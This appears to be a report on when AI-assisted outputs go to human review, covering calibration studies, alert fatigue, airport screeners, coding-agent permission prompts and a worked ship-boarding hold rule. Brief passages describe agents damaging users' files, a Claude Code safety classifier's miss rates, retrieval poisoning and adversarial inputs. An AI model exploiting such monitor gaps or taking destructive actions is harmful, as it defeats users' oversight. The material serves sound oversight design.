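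Conversely, a system's estimates can be far too high and still be a reasonable guide to which problems to try first. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry and estimate its chance of solving each one. Its average estimate on the 87 valid problems was 62 per cent, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine, or 10 per cent. However, it solved 24 per cent of the problems that it rated at 75 per cent or higher and 7 per cent of the rest.

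In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reported an average confidence of about 98 per cent on answers that were right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 estimated its accuracy better. On answers where it reported confidence of 90 per cent or more, its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy when the folder held only the relevant documents, and was about 5 points too high when the folder also held irrelevant ones. Across all six models, 72 per cent of the wrong answers in the harder condition came with confidence of at least 80 per cent, although the revised marking reduced this to about half.

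An organisation can correct a system's confidence figures using past cases with known outcomes. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes the usual method, which learns to convert raw scores to observed accuracy. If answers given with 98 per cent confidence are right 82 per cent of the time, the system reports 82 per cent instead. This would help users know how often to expect GPT-5.6 Sol to be right, but it would not help them choose cases for review, because nearly all its answers had confidence between 90 and 100 per cent.

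ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models from earlier in the year and before. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always reporting 25 per cent gives a score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that, while the best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access.

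Comparing confidence across models can be misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing an author's age and found that stated confidence varied more with which model had answered than with whether the answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88 per cent confidence and tended to be slightly more confident when wrong, while Fable 5 averaged 68 per cent and was slightly more confident when right. If a system sent every answer below 80 per cent confidence to a person, that person would review most of Fable 5's answers and few of Gemini's.

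Longer reasoning has mixed effects on calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 was better calibrated at standard and high reasoning effort than at low. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 questions about future events and found that all five were overconfident and that calibration was worse with more reasoning. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence before and after solving a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less well calibrated on logic questions after working through them. One possible reason is that a long argument can make a wrong answer look well supported.

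Another way to test a model is to see whether it declines to answer when it doesn't have the answer. The testing firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all responses that were not fully correct

The denominator is every response that isn't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50 per cent therefore means that when the model fails to give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

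Leading models differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had rates of 4 per cent at certain settings. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79 per cent. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, which implies that it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21 per cent it did not get right.

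A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, came third with 8 per cent. A low rate alone doesn't make a model good, since one that declined every question would score 0 per cent. But for a review trigger, a model that reliably declines may be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that guesses, because each refusal can send the case to a person.

### When the model chooses whether to ask

Some organisations let the model choose whether to act or hand a case over. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. All were less capable than today's leading models. The main tasks used records of human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. In a fifth task, about moral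 dilemmas for self-driving cars, the models handed over at least 68 per cent of cases.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and made a prediction. The case usually came with a hint that included an accuracy figure, such as that lenders approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

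The researchers varied the accuracy given in the hint and plotted how often each model handed cases over. They fitted a line to each model's results and defined its implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crossed 50 per cent. GPT-5-mini had a threshold of 53 per cent, so it tended to act even when its prediction was little better than a coin toss. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, had a threshold of 91 per cent. Two models had thresholds above 100 per cent, meaning that, according to the fitted line, they would hand over most cases even with perfect accuracy. Neither size nor design predicted a model's threshold.

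The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's handoff rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This assumes that a model responds to its own estimate as it would to a supplied figure. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 per cent). GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy was close to its real accuracy on average, at 80 per cent against 78, but the gaps ranged from 38 points too low on some loans to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

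Next, they tried to improve the choice by telling the models that an error cost four times as much as a handoff, letting them reason at greater length, or doing both. The table shows how often two of the models chose the option with the lower expected cost.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
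| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs and allowing longer reasoning worked best together, but fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy figure from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of a handoff. The model then chose correctly at least 98 per cent of the time in every test, including the film task, which it had not been trained on.

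The fine-tuned model relied on the researchers to supply the chance of being right. Without that figure, the model invented one, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and its success rate fell to about 84 per cent. The success rate fell further, to between 48 and 68 per cent, when an error counted as four times as bad as a handoff, because the right choice then depends closely on the figure. The model's arithmetic was still correct. The training had therefore taught it to do what a short formula could already do, but it still needed an outside source for the harder part, estimating the chance of being right.

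### Different settings, different cases for review

Even with one model and one threshold, which cases go to a person can depend on how a developer words the instructions. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics using eight setups, some of which included examples or asked for reasoning first. Each setup matched human coders on 68 to 70 per cent of the questions, but 24 per cent of the questions got different labels from different setups.

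Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sends an answer to a person when its score is below 0.99. Depending on the setup, the rule flagged between 0.9 and 41 per cent of answers. In the default setup, it flagged 36 per cent, and accuracy on the remaining answers was 84 per cent, up from 70 per cent overall. In the setup that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it flagged 0.9 per cent, and accuracy hardly changed.

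Part of that difference may come from how the software extracted the score. When the model wrote its reasoning first, the software could use the probability of a token that came before the final answer. But an organisation could easily make the same mistake, and a manager who saw only the overall accuracy would not notice. Someone should therefore recheck the threshold whenever the model, its instructions or the scoring software changes.

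A trigger based on disagreement between the eight setups would also have missed many doubtful answers. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label but the human coders gave a different one. The coders may sometimes have been wrong, since many questions covered several topics, but a reviewer might still want to see those cases.

The choice between model and human can also be uncertain. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) uses a routing rule that estimates whether the model or a human expert is more likely to be right. Conformal prediction then gives a set that can contain "model", "expert" or both, and a set with both means the evidence doesn't clearly favour either. The method led to safer decisions on tasks that included images and hate speech. In an intelligence unit, a set containing both could be a reason to have a person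 look at the case, or to ask a second reviewer if one is available.

### Why security is harder

An overall guarantee is almost meaningless when threats are rare, because a system can meet it while missing every threat. If one ship in 10,000 is a threat, as in the earlier example, a system that labels every ship harmless is right 99.99 per cent of the time, which easily meets a 90 per cent conformal guarantee. An organisation can calibrate threats and harmless cases separately, but it needs at least 9 confirmed threats for a useful 90 per cent guarantee on threats, and at least 99 for a 99 per cent one. At that rate, finding 99 threats means checking about a million ships.

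Organisations also learn the truth about only some cases. Inspectors mostly search ships already under suspicion, so the records contain little about the ships the system dismissed, which include any threats it missed. Random checks would help, as with the confident cases in the previous section, but when threats are rare, most checks will find nothing.

A new trade route, a new sensor or a war can also make last year's cases a poor guide to this year's. Conformal prediction then loses its guarantee because the old and new cases are no longer exchangeable, and the output may not show this. In Sánchez's study, adding irrelevant documents to the folder lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 points, depending on the model, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence in its highest range stayed at about 98 per cent.

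In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. If an organisation calibrates a system on routine cases, the system's confidence figures may be too high on the cases that analysts also find difficult.

Opponents pose a different problem from ordinary errors because they want the system to be confident and wrong. The system's past error rate is some guide when nobody has chosen the cases, but an opponent can look for the ones where it fails. All the signals described here depend at least partly on the input, and an opponent may control some of it. If a false record is consistent and looks ordinary, the model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer and repeat that answer twenty times, and the record can pass a test for unfamiliar input. The best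 protection is usually evidence that the opponent doesn't control, combined with some checks that the opponent can't predict.

### Confidence in old or false information

A system can be confident about something untrue even when nobody has deceived it. Its confidence usually depends on how well an answer fits the information it has, and depends little on whether that information is correct. Suppose a system is 95 per cent sure that a manifest lists machine tools. If one manifest in five of that kind is false, the chance that the ship is carrying machine tools is roughly 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent. Even if the system read the manifest perfectly, the chance would be only 80 per cent.

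Old information has a similar effect. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 mathematical problems and described five of them as open when other people had already solved them. The researchers blame out-of-date literature for some of the model's misplaced confidence. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) concerns cases where a system retrieves outdated documents and they override an answer the model would otherwise have got right.

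The age and origin of data therefore need their own triggers. Age should be measured from when someone last observed the fact, not from the date on the document, because a report written yesterday may rely on a satellite photograph from three years ago. The age limit should depend on how fast the subject changes, perhaps hours for a ship's position and months for the use of a building. If the observation is older than the limit or has no date, the case goes to a person, even when the system's confidence is 99 per cent.

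A reviewer should be able to trace each important claim to a source and open it. Sánchez distinguishes a citation, which the model supplies and which may not support the claim, from a "receipt", which another person can check against a stored file. While helping to prepare the study, Fable 5 gave Sánchez accurate tables and three false statements about the study's design, with no obvious difference in tone. Sánchez found the errors by comparing the statements with the original documents.

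## How many cases can reviewers handle before review becomes a formality?

A reviewer who opens the sources behind a claim needs several minutes per case, so the number of cases a system hands over largely determines how carefully reviewers can examine each one. When threats are rare, even an accurate system hands over more cases than most teams can read.

### A day's alerts

Suppose a system watches 100,000 events a day, such as logins or vehicles passing a gate, and ten of them are real threats. The system catches 90 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless events.

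true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

review time at five minutes each = 1,009 × 5 minutes ≈ 84 hours a day

An analyst who spends six hours of a shift on alerts reviews 72. The organisation therefore needs about 14 analysts on duty every day, and each will see a real threat about two days in three.

False alarms make up nearly all the work, and better detection would hardly change this, because catching all ten threats would add only one alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the system could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 11,000, instead of one in 100. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, credits Axelsson with the formal version of this base-rate argument.

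Now suppose the organisation has two analysts, with 12 hours of review time between them. They can give 144 alerts five minutes each and leave the other 865 unread, or they can give every alert 43 seconds. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple way to compare the two. Lijo treats checking as a search, in which the chance of finding a fault that is really there is:

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−time spent ÷ average time needed to find it)

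If analysts need five minutes on average to find a threat, a five-minute review finds 63 per cent of the threats it covers, and a 43-second review finds 13 per cent. Reviewing every alert for 43 seconds finds about 1.2 threats a day, against 0.8 for reviewing fewer alerts for five minutes each. But the formula assumes that the search starts at once. If an analyst needs a minute to open the records, the 43-second review finds nothing. Review is then a formality, because analysts put their names to every alert without looking at the evidence.

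### Alerts in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer networks for intrusions. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in these centres, cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day, and about 1,000 at the largest organisations. Other counts it cites go well above 10,000, partly because organisations tune their detectors differently. The 1,009 alerts in the example are therefore a plausible load for a large organisation.

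Five minutes per alert is optimistic. In a user study for *SherAgent* (2026), a system that helps trace attacks, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert, and hundreds of alerts a day still needed manual investigation after filtering. More than half of a sample of 596 alerts were the first of their kind, so analysts had no earlier case to compare them with. At 15 minutes each, the alerts in the example would take about 250 hours a day.

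Real threats can also be much rarer than in the example. The survey of alert screening cites measurements from one large centre where about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, an analyst reading 72 alerts a day would work for more than six months, on average, before seeing one. Some of the other alerts may have come from failed attacks, which an analyst might still want to know about.

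The survey suggests tracking the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts nobody has decided on. In the example, two careful analysts would leave 86 per cent of alerts undecided. A manager who set a target for this rate alone could easily make things worse, because analysts can bring it down to zero by closing every alert unread.

### Why screeners dismiss correct alarms

Some of the most direct evidence on how people treat frequent false alarms comes from airports. Explosives detection software draws a red frame around any part of an X-ray image that might contain explosives. At some airports, staff then search every flagged bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. At others, a screener first looks at the image and decides whether the alarm is real.

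David Huegli, Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues in Switzerland tested the second arrangement with 122 professional screeners and three simulated systems. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre that Schwaninger chairs, gives these results:

| Simulated system | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were real | Alarms that screeners accepted |
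|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Tuned for fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Active on only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

Screeners accepted alarms about as often as the alarms were right. With the typical system, they ignored roughly half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and often look like harmless organic material. They would have found more of these explosives if they had trusted every alarm. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Screeners learn from each false alarm that dismissing an alarm does no harm, and they seldom find out when they have wrongly dismissed one.

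Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger suggest in *Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task* (2019) that people facing difficult targets use probability matching, which means saying yes about as often as yes is the right answer. This is a poor strategy. If 30 per cent of alarms are real and a screener cannot tell which, accepting 30 per cent of them at random gives the right answer 58 per cent of the time and lets 70 per cent of the flagged bombs through. Rejecting every alarm would be right 70 per cent of the time but would let all the flagged bombs through. Accepting every alarm would stop them all, with seven needless searches for every three bombs, and is the best choice when a missed bomb is so much worse than a search. The screeners in the study did better than chance, since they accepted more true alarms than false ones.

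Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, made the task harder by hiding bombs in laptops and other electronic devices. The software flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images, so about a quarter of its alarms were right. Although the researchers told screeners its hit and false alarm rates beforehand, screeners distrusted its alarms, ignoring 42 per cent of the true ones when the device was alone in a tray and 54 per cent when it was inside a packed bag. They also relied too much on the absence of an alarm, missing 60 per cent of the unflagged bombs in trays and 82 per cent of those in bags. These rates imply that screeners using the software found about 54 per cent of all the bombs in trays and 39 per cent of those in bags, while the software alone found 75 per cent.

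Screeners did better in a later experiment. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed 99 screeners working with software whose alarms were right 60 per cent of the time. Screeners found 90 to 93 per cent of the bombs, which had the usual wires and detonators that trained screeners can recognise. Fewer false alarms and more recognisable bombs could each explain the improvement, and the experiments cannot separate the two. A new problem was that screeners were more likely to miss a knife when the software framed a harmless object in the same bag, with differences of about 8 percentage points between groups.

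CASRA recommends giving screeners clear instructions to send every flagged bag to the second search when fewer than half of a system's alarms are real. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) had already suggested making this step automatic. Checkpoints can probably cope if the software flags 5 per cent of bags, but not 20 per cent. The recommendation also depends on what follows the alarm. Searching a bag takes a few minutes and harms nobody. Similarly, an alarm about a ship could automatically start a manifest check, but it should not automatically start a boarding.

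### Why people miss rare threats

People detect a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, even when no software is involved. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* attributes this to a shift in how screeners tend to respond. Finding a bomb depends on how well a person can tell it from a harmless object and on how much evidence the person wants before stopping the bag. If one bag in 10,000 contains a bomb, almost every doubtful shape is harmless, so a screener who clears doubtful shapes is nearly always right and keeps the queue moving. But that screener may also clear a real bomb, even with no loss of skill at recognizing one.

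Many airports respond with threat image projection, which inserts stored pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn at once whether they caught the item, and managers get a detection rate they could not otherwise measure. According to CASRA, 2 to 4 per cent of images then contain a prohibited item, which is still far below the 24 per cent in the 2025 experiment. The experiment's researchers expect misplaced alarms to do more damage in real work, where threats are rarer.

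The method should work for other kinds of alert. In the example, 20 planted threats a day would raise the share of alerts worth stopping from 0.9 to 2.8 per cent and take less than two hours to review. If the analysts closed 15 of the 20 as harmless, their manager would know that the review was failing long before a real attack revealed it. But the planted cases have to resemble real ones, or analysts will learn to spot them.

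### What an approval rate shows

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer, and many ask permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users of the company's coding agent accept 93 per cent of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

These rates alone do not show that people have stopped reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful user who refuses those ten and 20 harmless ones has an approval rate of 97 per cent, the same as a careless user who refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all ten dangerous ones. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but it does not measure attention to danger either, because people often reject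 a plan when they want something different built.

A planted request gives a better test. For a coding study, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6 per cent. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

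Anthropic sells the agent and published these figures to justify replacing the requests with the classifier. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so developers at work might be more careful. The decline over a session could partly reflect differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest also saw the most requests. Still, the testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, so developers could refuse three times as many and still approve most of them.

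*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, it was 70 per cent, compared with 43 per cent of the others, so awareness of the risk does not seem to be enough. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many requests they approve. Developers who looked at a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after a change were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete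 to check.

Many permission requests give the user little to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

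Attention may also fade over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the study had no direct measure of code quality, and if the agents' code improved, a sensible reviewer would also approve more of it and comment less.

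People who approve fewer individual steps may be supervising in another way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions in which experienced users let the agent work unattended for longer but interrupted it more often.

### How industry limits alarms

Refineries and power stations faced this problem decades ago. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion there in 1994. Industry bodies have since written guidance on alarm management, notably EEMUA 191, from an association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation.

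ISA-18.2 reserves the word alarm for a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. For each proposed alarm, engineers write down its cause, what the operator should do, how long the operator has, and what will happen if nobody acts. If there is nothing for the operator to do, the signal goes into a log instead. Engineers then give each remaining alarm a priority based on the consequences and the time available. A common target is about 80 per cent low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high, because the high-priority label does little to help operators decide what to handle first if half the alarms have it.

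Under the standard's guidelines, about six alarms an hour is acceptable for one operator, about 12 is the most one operator can manage, and more than ten in ten minutes is a flood. The alerts in the example arrive at 42 an hour, three and a half times the manageable maximum. Even 12 an hour would be too many for most security analysts. Plant alarms usually have a known cause and a set response, but an analyst who needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate each security alert can handle only three to six an hour.

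Removing alarms is also riskier in security than in an industrial plant, because an attacker may look for the conditions that no longer trigger one. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examined collections of detection rules and found that exclusions, which stop a rule from firing on cases that analysts consider harmless, accumulate and persist. An exclusion that made sense for one piece of software can later hide an attack that imitates that software. Plant operators can "shelve" an alarm, which silences it for a set time. Security teams could similarly give exclusions an expiry date.

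### What each remedy lets through

The next table applies four remedies to the same 100,000 events. The effects of the higher threshold and of grouping are assumptions, and the rates for the second check come from a published test.

| Remedy | Cases to review | Hours of review | Threats lost before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,009 | 84 | 1 |
| Higher threshold: 70% of threats caught, 0.1% of harmless events flagged | 107 | 9 | 3 |
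| Grouping: five alerts to a case, eight minutes each | 202 | 27 | 1 |
| Second automated check | 275 | 23 | about 1.3 |
| More staff | 1,009 | 84 | 1 |

Raising the alert threshold saves the most time here, but the system then misses two more threats every day. These are the threats with the faintest signs, which are the kind a careful attacker tries to leave. The misses are also easy to overlook because they produce no alert for anyone to review.

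Grouping puts related alerts, such as all those from the same computer, into one case. No alerts are discarded before review, and an analyst may recognise an attack from several alerts that look harmless separately. But if the grouping is wrong, a real threat can end up in a case with four false alarms, and an analyst who closes the case after reading the first two alerts may dismiss the threat without reading it.

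*SIR-Bench* (2026) provides figures for a second check by an AI agent that investigates alerts. The agent missed 14 of 475 real threats and forwarded 85 of 319 false alerts. According to the benchmark, experienced analysts under time pressure typically catch 85 to 90 per cent of real threats and reject 70 to 80 per cent of false ones. In the example, an agent with the same error rates as the one tested would remove nearly three-quarters of the work and miss one more threat about every four days. But 60 per cent of the test cases were real threats, so the agent's accuracy could be quite different on a stream of alerts where fewer than 1 per cent are real.

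A second check misses the most errors when the same things mislead both checks. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier blocks 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. The second stage rechecks only what the first blocks, which cuts false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raises misses to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and its system goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

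Adding staff gives each alert its full five minutes, and the organisation loses no additional threats before review. But 99 per cent of the alerts are still false, so analysts still have just as much reason to expect the next one to be false. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals, which might help. The airport screeners had no backlog and up to 15 seconds for each image, the limit many airports use, but they still dismissed about half of the true alarms when the bombs were hard to recognise.

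## What must a trigger specify, and what do official rules require?

A trigger must specify in advance which cases go to a reviewer, what has to wait for the review, and what the reviewer should check. Without these decisions, extra reviewers are of little use. "Review high-risk reports" is too vague, because two careful officers could read the same report and disagree about whether it is high-risk.

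### The parts of a usable trigger

A trigger must specify a condition that a clerk or a program can check, such as "the newest photograph of the cargo is more than 14 days old". "The evidence is weak" is a poor condition, because applying it takes the same judgment that the reviewer is there to provide. The trigger must also name the action it blocks, or the operation may finish before the review does. That action should be a specific step, because people may disagree about whether a hold on "the operation" covers fuelling an aircraft.

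The rule should name the reviewer's post and a deputy, so that cases don't wait for someone on leave. It should set a deadline, counted back from the moment the action becomes irreversible, and list the evidence that must reach the reviewer. An officer who receives only the system's conclusion has no way to check it beyond judging whether it sounds plausible.

The rule must also specify what happens if nobody answers and who may override the hold, and any override should leave a written record. One congressional measure, summarised in AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days when it waives its own rules on autonomous weapons. The notice must give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected length of the waiver. Thirty days is far too long for a single operation, but an override record should contain roughly the same information.

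Finally, someone has to test the trigger. Replaying past cases shows which ones would have met the condition, but not whether the hold works, so the organisation also needs drills in which staff plant a suitable case and check whether the aircraft stay on the ground. Software teams already use automatic gates that block a new version of an AI model if it misses a safety threshold. But *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of such controls and found many designs and prototypes but fewer trials in realistic conditions.

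### When nobody answers

If the deadline passes in silence, the action either waits or goes ahead. Going ahead risks a wrongful action, and waiting risks a failure to act. If q is again the probability that the threat is real, waiting has the lower expected cost when:

q < cost of a wrongful action ÷ (cost of a wrongful action + cost of failing to act)

With the earlier losses of 200 for a false alarm and 50 for a miss, the system should treat silence as a hold whenever q is below 80 per cent. Holding often loses less than that. If the navy can follow a ship and board it tomorrow, waiting might lose only 5, and holding is better until q reaches about 98 per cent. Waiting also loses little for most arrests, and for strikes on buildings, which will still be there the next day.

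In air defence, the answer can be the opposite. Suppose a warship's radar picks up an object that is either an incoming missile or a decoy. Firing at a decoy wastes an interceptor, a loss of 1, while failing to fire at a missile is a loss of 1,000. Holding fire is then better only if the chance of a missile is below 0.1 per cent. But if the object is either a missile or an airliner, and shooting down an airliner is a loss of 5,000, holding fire is better whenever the chance of a missile is below about 83 per cent. A crew therefore needs different defaults for different places, and commanders have to choose them before an attack.

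The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, normally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts certain weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. An operator supervises these weapons and can stop an engagement, but they fire unless the operator intervenes. The exemption covers only weapons that target equipment such as missiles and drones, and it removes only the senior review of the weapon itself.

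During a hold, forces can still take reversible steps, such as following the ship or moving their own people out of range. Waiting may do more harm as time passes, for example as the ship nears a port where the navy can't follow it, so an unanswered case should move up to a more senior officer at a fixed time.

### A specification for intercepting a ship

The following rule applies to an invented case in which a naval task group is considering boarding a merchant ship because of an AI-assisted report about its cargo. The boats and helicopters are due to leave at 16:00.

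| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | A plan to board a ship by force relies on a report that an AI system helped to produce, or on a report with no record of how its author produced it. The system's confidence makes no difference. |
| Blocked action | No boat or aircraft leaves to board the ship. Crews may prepare, and may track the ship from a distance. |
| Reviewers | A cargo analyst who did not work on the report checks the evidence. The task group commander then decides whether to board. |
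| Deadline | Planners send the case at least 3 hours 50 minutes before departure. |
| Evidence supplied | The original manifest, intercepts and images, with the date of each observation; the questions put to the AI system and its answers; any source that disagrees. |
| Tests the report must pass | Someone observed the ship's position in the past two hours. Someone observed the cargo in the past 14 days, and the ship has not visited a port or met another vessel since. At least two sources with separate origins support the claim, and no unresolved conflict remains. |
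| No answer | The hold continues. The case goes to the deputy analyst after one hour and to fleet headquarters at 16:00. |
| Override | Only the fleet commander can lift the hold early. The commander records which test the report failed, why the boarding cannot wait and what evidence they read. The override covers one boarding, and an inspector receives the record within 24 hours. |
| Testing | Every three months, staff run one drill with a planted false report and another in which the analyst does not answer. They repeat both after any change to the AI system. |

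The deadline allows three hours for a slow review, 30 minutes to find a free analyst and 20 minutes for a halt order to arrive, so the case has to reach the analyst's desk by 12:10. The hold applies before departure, whereas with the Chinese ship, planes were already flying when officials looked again.

The limit on the age of the cargo observation has two parts because observations don't become outdated at a steady rate. A sealed container is the same after ten days at sea but may be gone after an hour in port. Sources are counted by origin rather than by document, so two agencies that quote the same intercept count as one source, and an AI summary of the intercept doesn't add another.

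Suppose the report arrives at 09:00 with a stated confidence of 96 per cent that the ship is carrying missile parts. It relies on a photograph of crates loaded 11 days ago, an intercepted message and a report from an allied agency. Planners send the case to the analyst at 10:00. The analyst finds that the ship called at a port six days ago, after the photograph was taken, and that the allied report quotes the same intercept. The photograph and the intercept still count as two separate sources, and all three documents are genuine and agree with each other, but the report fails the test on the cargo because the crates may have been unloaded in port. The teams stay where they are, and the commander can send a patrol aircraft to photograph the deck or ask the port for its records.

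Now suppose the only instruction is "escalate if uncertain". The system is 96 per cent confident and the planners have three documents that agree, so nobody feels uncertain or escalates. An inspector couldn't later show that anyone had broken the rule, because everyone could truthfully say they were sure. Even if a junior analyst did have doubts at 15:30, the instruction doesn't identify anyone to call, and it doesn't stop the helicopters from leaving at 16:00.

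The vague instruction's one advantage is that it can cover a danger nobody foresaw when writing the rule. An analyst may notice that a manifest uses the wrong typeface, and no list of conditions would include that. It is probably best to keep the fixed conditions and also let any staff member start the same hold by giving a written reason. The reason need not be a good one, since a needless hold on a ship that the navy can follow does little harm.

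A weakness of fixed limits is that planners who are keen to board will be tempted to describe one source as two, or to hurry because the photograph turns 14 days old at midnight. It helps with the first problem if an analyst from outside the planning team opens the original records. An inspector can look for the second by checking how many cases pass with only a few hours to spare.

### Reports that set off no trigger

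A trigger can look successful because nobody examines the reports it lets through. Suppose an intelligence unit produces 5,000 AI-assisted reports a month. Its triggers stop 200 of them, and reviewers find that 60 of the 200 are false. If nobody checks the other 4,800, the unit can't tell whether it is catching nearly all its false reports or only a few.

To find out, the unit can pick 100 of the other 4,800 reports at random and review them just as carefully. If two are false, then:

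estimated false reports missed = 2 ÷ 100 × 4,800 = 96

share of false reports caught = 60 ÷ (60 + 96) ≈ 38%

An estimate based on two errors is rough, and the number missed could plausibly be from about 12 to 340. But the unit now has reason to suspect that its triggers miss more than they catch, and further samples will narrow the range. Even if the 100 reports had contained no errors, by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or 144 missed reports a month.

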